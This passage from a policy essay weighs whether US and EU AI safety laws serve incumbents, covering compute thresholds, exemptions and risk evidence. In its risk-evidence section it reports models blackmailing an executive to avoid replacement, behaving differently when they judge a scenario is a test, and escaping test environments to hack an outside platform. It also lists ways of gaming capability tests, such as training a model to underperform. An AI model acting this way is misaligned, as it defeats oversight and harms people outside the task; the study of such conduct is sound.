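Wilson's scheme can't settle this disagreement. Peter Schuck, a law professor who reviewed the book, asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. That fairly describes the Illinois law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Cameron objects that the distribution of costs is itself a result of politics, and prefers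 to ask which groups are organised. By that measure AI safety is closer to interest-group politics, since trade associations and safety campaigners are both well organised. Cameron's objection also matters in practice, because a bill's sponsor can decide who bears the costs and may reduce opposition by exempting startups.

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm profits from a rule that it must also obey. The paper is about antitrust law, which had concentrated on firms that cut prices to ruin a competitor. A price war costs the large firm money from the start, whereas raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business. The paper notes that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

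Their model has one large, low-cost firm that sets the price and many small firms that take it as given. A rule that raises the small firms' cost of producing each unit leads them to sell less at any given price, so the large firm can charge more. The large firm gains if, at its original level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.

Let *c* be the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and *σ* the large firm's share of the market. Let *d* be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *s* the percentage by which small firms expand when it does. For small changes, the price the large firm can charge rises by

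*c* × (1 − *σ*)*s* ÷ [(1 − *σ*)*s* + *d*].

Suppose the large firm has 60 per cent of the market, *s* is 2 and *d* is 1. A rule that adds 9 dollars to the small firms' cost per unit lets the large firm charge 4 dollars more. If the rule costs the large firm 1 dollar per unit, it gains 3 dollars on each unit it sells, but if the rule costs it 5 dollars, it loses 1 dollar. The large firm also loses if buyers can easily go elsewhere. If *d* is 8, the price rises by only 82 cents, which is less than the rule costs the large firm even at 1 dollar per unit. An AI developer whose customers could switch to a free model may be in this position.

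The formula concerns costs that rise with output, but many duties in AI safety laws impose costs that barely do. Writing a safety framework or paying for a yearly audit costs much the same whether a developer has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost gives the surviving rivals no reason to produce less, so it helps the incumbent mainly by driving some firms out or keeping others from entering. Salop and Scheffman allow for both effects.

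Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) turned the idea into a test for laws in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and secure monopoly profits, one can dismiss the theory that firms in the industry sought it for that purpose. The test can rule out this explanation but not confirm it because, as they say, a regulation can make consumers better off and some producers richer at the same time.

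### A fixed cost of ten million dollars

Suppose a law requires every developer of advanced models to spend 10 million dollars a year on safety staff, reports and audits. The effect of a developer's size does not depend on this invented figure.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone pays | Cost as a share of revenue if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
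| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

The largest developer could recover its 10 million dollars by raising prices 0.1 per cent, provided it kept its customers, while the smallest would have to raise them 20 per cent. A large developer can therefore gain overall even if the law removes only a little competition, which is a good reason to be suspicious of a uniform rule.

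Rules that drive out small firms raise prices only if those firms were holding prices down. The R Street Institute, which thinks incumbents have a motive to seek such rules, reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, with about ten more close behind. It also reports that the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. If the leading companies keep undercutting one another, the loss of a rival with 50 million dollars in revenue might raise prices by less than 0.1 per cent.

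Exempting small firms changes who pays for compliance. In a hypothetical industry, three developers have 10 billion dollars in revenue each and twenty have 50 million each. If all of them must comply, at 10 million dollars a year each, the industry spends 230 million, and the small developers pay 200 million of it. If the law exempts firms with revenue below 500 million, the total falls to 30 million and the three large developers pay all of it. They then can't use the rule to raise their small rivals' costs.

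The exemption creates a different problem for developers just above the revenue threshold. A developer that grows from 499 million to 501 million dollars in revenue gains 2 million but has to spend 10 million more. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it must reach about 550 million before it is as well off as it was just below the threshold. Until then, it has a reason to delay a large contract. It might also consider selling itself to an incumbent, which already has a safety department and could cover the extra models for less than 10 million. The threshold therefore spares the smallest firms but burdens a challenger just as it becomes a serious competitor. At 2 per cent of revenue, the cost would hinder a challenger's growth without preventing it, and a legislature could remove the jump by phasing in the duties.

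### The thresholds in actual laws

The three American laws in the dispute cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserve the heavier duties for developers whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions "materially identical" across the three states, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law covers a model only if the computing for it also cost more than 100 million dollars.

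| Law or bill | Financial line | Effect on a developer with little revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million; no revenue line | Full duties if its model is covered |
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Lighter duties only |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million, and computing costs above $100 million | Exempt from the heavier duties |
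| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Lighter duties only |
| EU general-purpose model rules | None; duties depend on the model | Full duties if its model is covered |

SB 1047 and the EU rules could burden a young company that has a very capable model but few customers. But SB 1047 would have applied to such a company only if it had spent more than $100 million on training, so it would hardly have been a small startup. The three state laws exempt a company with almost no sales from their heavier duties, even if it has raised billions from investors. This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's sales, but it makes the laws poor tools for keeping newcomers out.

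The thresholds also apply to corporate groups. Latham & Watkins report that Illinois adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a large company can't avoid the law by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Moving wouldn't help either, because the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A foreign rival above the threshold therefore has the same duties as an American one.

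A law that spares small firms can still be captured. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler expected politics to favour small firms within an industry, because they have more influence over a legislature than over a market. Under the American oil import quotas, refineries using up to 10,000 barrels a day could import 11.4 per cent of what they used, while those using 300,000 or more could import only 3.8 per cent. Stigler still regarded the quotas as a gift to the industry. A revenue threshold limits how much a law can harm new competitors, but large developers may have shaped other parts of the same law.

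### What compliance costs, and who else pays

Few published estimates put a dollar figure on complying with these laws, so claims that they will crush startups and claims that the cost is trivial are both largely guesses. The research on small AI companies mostly concerns other rules. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) argued that startups deploying AI products face a "compliance trap" because the lack of standard rules could ruin them financially and give the technology giants an advantage. The paper appeared before any of the American laws in dispute had passed.

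New York's threshold allows a rough estimate of how much compliance adds to the cost of a model. Computing for a covered model costs more than $100 million, so a safety programme costing $10 million would add less than 10% to that bill, and one costing $1 million would add less than 1%. To show that paperwork alone keeps out firms able to train these models, a critic would need evidence that it costs tens of millions of dollars. The estimate excludes delay and legal liability, which could cost more than the paperwork.

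A law that exempts smaller companies can still raise their costs. Most of them build products on a large developer's model, and if the law makes each use of that model more expensive, such as by requiring extra monitoring, the developer will probably pass on some of the cost. A fixed audit fee is less likely to reach them quickly, since it doesn't change the developer's most profitable price. A large developer may also require its customers to keep records or report misuse because it needs the information for its own reports. This work would be a greater burden for a company with five employees than for a bank.

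Companies that adapt an existing model may also be classed as frontier developers. The Illinois law counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a purpose). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, refers to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a startup that makes small changes to a very large open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, must count computing that another company paid for, which would make the startup a frontier developer in law. With revenue under 500 million dollars, it would have only the lighter duties, but it might need a lawyer to confirm that. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the question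 will matter to more companies each year.

These costs can be reduced without repealing any rules. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* proposed "compliance as a service", in which a specialist firm learns the rules once and sells the work to many startups. If a hundred startups shared a 10-million-dollar programme, each would pay 100,000 dollars, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a firm earning 50 million. Shared definitions across state laws also help. Latham & Watkins expects nearly every developer that California or New York covers to fall under the Illinois law as well, so one legal analysis will cover much of all three.

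### Stigler's four benefits and their AI counterparts

Compliance costs are a clumsy way to help an incumbent. Stigler listed four benefits that are more direct and that an industry may want from the state, each of which has a counterpart in AI policy: money, control over who enters the market, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

**Subsidy.** Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have obtained tax exemptions from American states. Stigler thought that powerful industries usually prefer other favours to subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who share the money. Airlines, for instance, soon moved away from competitive bidding for their air-mail contracts. A tax break that only owners of huge data centres can use would attract fewer newcomers. Such exemptions are also separate from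 safety law, since a state can grant them without regulating AI models.

Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek to control entry to its market. His evidence included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the federal insurer of bank deposits, whose powers had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 per cent. The nearest AI proposal is to require a licence to develop or release large models. Teachout says AI companies have been pushing for a new federal agency to issue such licences. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for frontier AI, acknowledges that several analyses expect such rules to concentrate development in large organisations. It mentions capture as one way this could happen, with larger firms lobbying successfully against smaller ones.

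A licence deserves more suspicion than a reporting duty because officials can refuse it. A startup can pay to produce a report, but it can't overcome a refusal by spending more. The federal draft of June 2026 would have licensed auditors rather than developers, giving the government control over who enters the auditing business. This could still affect developers if few auditors were licensed and they charged high fees.

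Industries sometimes seek rules that suppress substitutes for their products. Butter producers wanted restrictions on margarine, and railways wanted them on lorries. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more. A lorry that served two stations competed with the railway between them. Protecting the roads can't explain the difference, because a heavy load does the same damage wherever the lorry stops, so the difference is unusually good evidence that the rule was meant to protect the railways.

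Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for the products of the largest closed AI developers. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the American government ban its models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial lead. This competition gives the labs a motive to favor restrictions on open models, but there is also a safety reason for treating those models differently, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

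A rule restricting open models would have a plausible purpose if it applied only above a level of danger at which closed models were also restricted, with extra precautions because open models cannot be recalled once released. If it banned weak open models while leaving stronger and equally hazardous closed ones alone, it would resemble the Texan 7,000-pound limit on lorries. A ban on models from one country needs a reason connected with that country, such as espionage, and its supporters should be able to say why it covers copies that run entirely on an American company's own computers.

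**Price-fixing.** No prominent AI proposal would have the government set prices. The closest counterpart is an antitrust exemption that would let competing labs coordinate. Teachout strongly opposes this, arguing that companies can share safety information without an exemption and that the largest ones could use an exemption to form a cartel free from the usual pressure of liability.

Economic research supports her worry. Salop and colleagues showed that a rule which raises costs throughout an industry can increase every producer's profits, because it cuts output much as a secret agreement between them would. They also considered a political contest in which the firms that gain from a rule must outbid those that stand to lose. Consumers do not bid, and the resulting rule maximises the industry's total profit. An agreement among all the leading labs to release new models more slowly could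 raise their profits in the same way, even if it harmed no startups.

Teachout's point about sharing information does not fully answer the case for an exemption. Labs can exchange details of a security flaw without restricting their output, but an agreement to hold back a dangerous model does restrict it, and a lab that fears losing customers may refuse to wait unless others do too. A narrow exemption, which only let labs delay models that fail a published test, for a limited time and under an outside body's supervision, would give them little opportunity to collude. Extending it to general discussion of prices, customers or release dates would add no safety benefit.

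### Is AI safety especially prone to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI regulation is unusually vulnerable to capture. Dickinson summarises the reasons as rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Dickinson adds that governments struggle to hire AI specialists, and that even a good specialist in an agency may not know how companies use their systems in practice. Officials therefore turn to the companies, which may recommend their own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will find them hard to follow.

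The R Street Institute adds public alarm to the list of reasons. It relies on Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that favor a ban on selling alcohol, the first for profit and the second on principle. In AI the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, whose moral standing gives cover to companies that want to burden their rivals. R Street says such an alliance need not be cynical and that the result is the same either way. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, however, only a cynical alliance could be capture, because a sincere company lacks the intent that capture requires.

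These conditions make capture easier, but we can't infer from them whether a captured rule will be harsh or weak. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to get a harsh rule for its rivals or a weak one for itself. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak rules. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted its 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Accounts of industry influence are therefore plentiful, but the count doesn't measure how often influence changed a rule, and the researchers chose articles about occasions when lobbying was likely.

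Justifying the word "especially" also requires a comparison with other industries. Drug companies and banks know more than their regulators too, and governments have responded partly by making them hand over information. SB 53 requires some of this disclosure from AI developers, so it reduces one of the conditions that worry Metcalf. But developers still choose much of what goes into their published safety frameworks, and officials who can't judge a framework will learn little from it.

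People who accept Metcalf's warning disagree about the remedy. Dickinson would rely mostly on the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which no AI company wrote, while the R Street Institute prefers private standards and insurance. But large developers can dominate private standards bodies too, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. Teachout shares Dickinson's respect for existing law but wants to add safety laws. She would spread enforcement among state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that a company that captured the federal regulator could still be sued by the others.

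## Whether the rules track measured risk

A rule that serves the public should apply to models where the evidence shows danger and relax where it shows none. A clause that does this is less suspicious, even if it burdens an incumbent's rivals. A captured rule would more likely cover what the rivals build or exempt what the incumbent builds, regardless of the danger.

This test asks whether there is evidence for the hazard an AI law addresses, whether the law's criteria for coverage pick out hazardous systems, whether its duties reduce the hazard, and whether legislators revise it when the evidence changes. Current laws do fairly well on the first question and much less well on the second.

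### The evidence for the hazards

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the National Law Review. The law lists three main routes to such an incident: expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Researchers can't wait for such an incident to learn how likely one is, so they measure the abilities that would make it possible.

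The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a sceptic can fairly argue that the result is weak evidence of what the model could do against a well-guarded bank.

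Real break-ins have since weakened that objection. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had staged the attack. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, though Newsom was arguing for new powers, and a count of incidents doesn't measure how serious each one was.

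The risk from biological weapons is harder to study because the decisive experiment would be unethical. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. But answering questions about a virus is not the same as growing one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more informative design, in which researchers compare how often novices succeed at a simulated version of the task with and without a model.

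In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that chance easily explains.

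This is probably the sceptics' best evidence that high test scores exaggerate the danger. However, only nine people in the whole trial finished the sequence, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, which is evidence that some people want to do this but not that the models made them able to.

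Until 2026 most of the evidence on loss of control came from staged scenarios. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI scheming with 1970s studies that credited apes with language. It criticised the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and readily reading human motives into the results.

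The blackmail study gives some support to both sides. In a further experiment, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it treated it as a test. A staged scenario may therefore understate the problem, although the researchers could not assign the two kinds of reasoning at random. The escapes of 2026 show that developers' containment can fail when nobody has scripted the failure. This is what matters for a safety law, even though the escapes don't settle what, if anything, models want.

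The evidence of risk is good for cyberattacks and failed containment, but uncertain for biological weapons. A legislator could reasonably act on it, and it is hard to argue that large developers invented the dangers to get themselves regulated.

### How a compute threshold works

None of these measurements determines which models the laws cover. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total, a tenth of California's figure.

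A developer can estimate the total before it starts. For an ordinary model the usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is well over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

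If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for 2 dollars an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly 140 million dollars. With 30,000 chips, the work would take a little over three months. A California Legislature bill analysis quotes supporters of SB 53 who praised the threshold for reaching only well-resourced companies that were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models.

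Legislators had other good reasons for counting operations. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows the size of a run in advance but may not discover a dangerous ability until training is over. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the same threshold, 10²⁶, in almost the same words, for its reporting requirements.

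Still, computation is only a proxy for danger. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that a covered model must also be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and handle a wide range of tasks. A specialised model for designing viruses, trained only on genetic sequences, might fall outside SB 53 however much computing went into it.

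### Frontier models below the line

Training compute is now a poor stand-in for risk. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

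SB 53 counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning is the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the first stage and 3 × 10²⁵ in the second would total 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. Anthropic's figures apparently already include the second stage, so counting it would not bring more of the company's models under the law. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the figures include it.

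A Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, even if it is the most capable model on the market. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, which the law defines as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition has no expiry date, so one such model is enough, even if it is still in training. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, thought Anthropic's statement was consistent with its Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold. If either is, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer.

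The distinction affects what the public learns. According to the National Law Review, a large frontier developer, one with revenue above the threshold, must publish a safety framework, review it annually, and publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model.

| Has the developer trained or begun any model above 10²⁶? | Model it is about to release | What SB 53 requires |
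|---|---|---|
| Yes | Above 10²⁶ | A safety framework and a report on this model |
| Yes | Below 10²⁶ | A safety framework, but no report on this model |
| No | Below 10²⁶ | Neither |

A developer in the second row can still publish reports, but it can also stop. The law also leaves out most accidents involving such a model, because its definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident mostly refer to frontier models. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their duties don't apply to the model either. Europe's lower threshold probably covers many of these Claude models, though Anthropic hasn't given exact totals for each.

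A compute threshold can cover more models each year and still miss some of the most dangerous ones, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Suppose that computation falls to a third every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2025 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, barely enough to reach the European threshold. Meanwhile, developers with growing budgets may train more models above the threshold, as the projections that Crowell & Moring cite suggest.

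McCandlish's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify how much computation a model used. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the estimate after reading Anthropic's statement. An inspector with access to a company's records could do better, but members of the public have to rely on the developer's statements to know whether a model is covered.

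The reporting threshold could favor Anthropic over its competitors. If Anthropic releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a less efficient rival releases a weaker one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, only the rival must report. A rule written for Anthropic would have roughly this effect. But the threshold came from a 2023 federal order, and there is no sign that Anthropic sought it because it expected its models to fall below it. Anthropic also volunteered the figures that exposed the gap.

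### Other triggers and how to game them

An agency could instead regulate models by what they can do, running tests like those described above and applying the law to any model that reaches a set level of, say, hacking skill. This would cover a dangerous model that was trained efficiently and exempt a large one that is harmless. But the law would then depend heavily on the tests, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

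Tests become less useful for setting rules as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores much above 93 are practically impossible without cheating, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A law that set its trigger at 90 per cent would soon have covered every leading model without helping officials identify which posed more risk.

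Developers can also game a test directly. They might submit an unfinished version of a model, allow it too few attempts, withhold the software tools that real users would have, or train it to do badly on questions an agency is known to use. If they choose their own danger levels, as many do in their safety frameworks, they can set them well above what their next model can do. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments to SB 53 that would have made developers state such levels and disclose when a model passed them. Self-chosen levels are useful for disclosure, but they shouldn't determine whether the law applies to a company.

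Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an intermediate approach, with common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Researchers often express loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects the effect of more efficient methods.

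Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers. A legal limit on loss would also encourage developers to shift more effort to that stage. Kaplan's employer competes with Pachocki's, but the objection follows from how the measure works, so its merit doesn't depend on who raises it.

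Broader indices have problems too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic maintains its own version. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group that created the index, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A regulator could use such a score only after getting the tests and running them itself.

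Another approach is to regulate the developer, since a company like Anthropic is a major developer even if one of its models falls below the threshold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental prices assumed earlier, that would pay for about seventy training runs of 10²⁶ operations, although much of it must go to serving customers.

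The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative on file with the California Attorney General, contains an example of a developer-level trigger. Its measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, and more than 500 employees working on AI. To be covered, a company would also have to control systems of frontier capability. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, describes an initiative of this design in which a new state commission would set the capability threshold.

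Companies could avoid rules based on company size by hiring contractors instead of employees, moving research into a joint venture, or keeping a private valuation low. Rules that count affiliates together prevent some of this. A small group that copied a powerful model, or distilled it by training its own model on the larger model's answers, would be exempt without trying to avoid the rules, because it would have neither the staff nor the spending to be covered. And when a law covers only developers that meet both a scale test and a capability test, a developer that fails either one is exempt.

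A legislature could instead apply the law to any model that exceeds a compute threshold or fails an outside body's tests, and to every advanced model from a developer that spends more than a fixed sum on computing. A developer could evade such a law only by avoiding all three triggers, but the law would also cover more harmless systems. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations go further in one respect by including baseline standards for all AI companies. These standards would fit the risk better by closing the gap that McCandlish's figures exposed, but depending on what they require, they could also favor incumbents by bringing back the fixed costs that the present thresholds spare small firms.

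### Whether the duties do anything

A well-chosen trigger is useful only if the duties it activates are effective. The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53, and the law did poorly. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 treats a loss of control as reportable when it causes death or bodily injury, and has a separate clause for models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside both clauses, so the definition leaves out the kind of near miss that officials could learn from before anybody dies.

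There may also be a problem with public disclosure. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, says that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so when it released new models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, presents this as a possible violation. If the group is right, the law at least gave outsiders a written promise to check the company against, but whether that makes a model safer depends on what the state does next.

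The law's more promising duties concern danger inside the companies. A large developer's framework must cover the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight, according to JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full text for five years. These requirements address the events of July 2026 quite directly. Nobody has yet measured whether companies with such frameworks have fewer model escapes, so the effect of these duties is still a matter of judgement.

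### Whether legislators correct the rule

California's legislature anticipated that its definition of "frontier" would become outdated. In its findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, it concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require new legislation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian publisher of *Reason*, likewise says the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating that definition.

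The law's process for updating its compute threshold is weak. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must review the definitions and send recommendations to the legislature, but it can't change the threshold. An earlier text let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. SB 1047 was more flexible because a state agency would have set the number of operations from 2027, as the committee noted at the time.

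The timing of the first review is also unlucky. The department said it would consider only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish published Anthropic's figures. It can still use the figures, because it must assess recent evidence, but it would have to do so within weeks.

European officials have more discretion. The European Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and it can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk based on other criteria, such as its abilities and number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not present such risks. The threshold therefore matters less than in California, where it determines whether a model is covered. This discretion also creates a risk, because each decision about a single model gives its developer something to lobby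 for.

California's politicians have at least reacted to the evidence. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on independent verification and AI auditors, and ordered agencies to implement them faster. The November recommendations, made with advice from four outside experts, would add mandatory testing at every stage of development and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

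Proposals have become stricter after a series of escapes, as the public-interest account predicts, though none is law yet. The other half of the test is whether legislatures relax these duties when the evidence is reassuring. No legislature has yet done this, and the laboratory trial in biology does not seem to have prompted anyone to propose it.

### What a poor fit can prove

The compute threshold fits the risk badly, but its history suggests more ordinary explanations than capture. Officials picked a round number in 2023, when large training runs and capable models still went together fairly reliably. State legislators copied it because companies already understood it, and researchers then found ways to get more capability out of less computation. Error, haste and technical change would each produce a poor fit without any industry pressure. A large company could also lobby for a well-aimed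 safety rule because it expects its rivals to fail the test, so a good fit doesn't rule out industry influence.

The test also depends on evidence that the regulated companies largely control. They run many of the evaluations, decide which outsiders get access, and know how much computation a model took. A company that wants strict rules for its competitors gains from alarming results, while one with a model to release gains from reassuring ones. The evaluation group METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgement about material they can't see.

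Anthropic itself argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI laboratories. It proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These figures would help, provided that someone else could check them and every developer used the same definitions. Until then, evidence that a company could not easily have shaped, such as the randomised trial in biology or a break-in with an outside victim, should carry more weight.

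Until McCandlish's disclosure in December 2026, legislators who kept 10²⁶ as California's only trigger could say they didn't know that frontier models had fallen below it. If they keep it through 2027, they will no longer be able to say that, although they might still be keeping it out of inertia. There would be much stronger reason to suspect capture if the department recommended a better definition and the developers with exempt models then worked to defeat it.

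## Job moves between AI companies and government

Many officials who set thresholds and test AI models used to work for an AI company or its investors, or later go to work for one. Critics call these moves the revolving door, and often treat a single move as proof of capture. Economists studying other industries have found that the revolving door makes some officials softer and others tougher.

### What each account predicts

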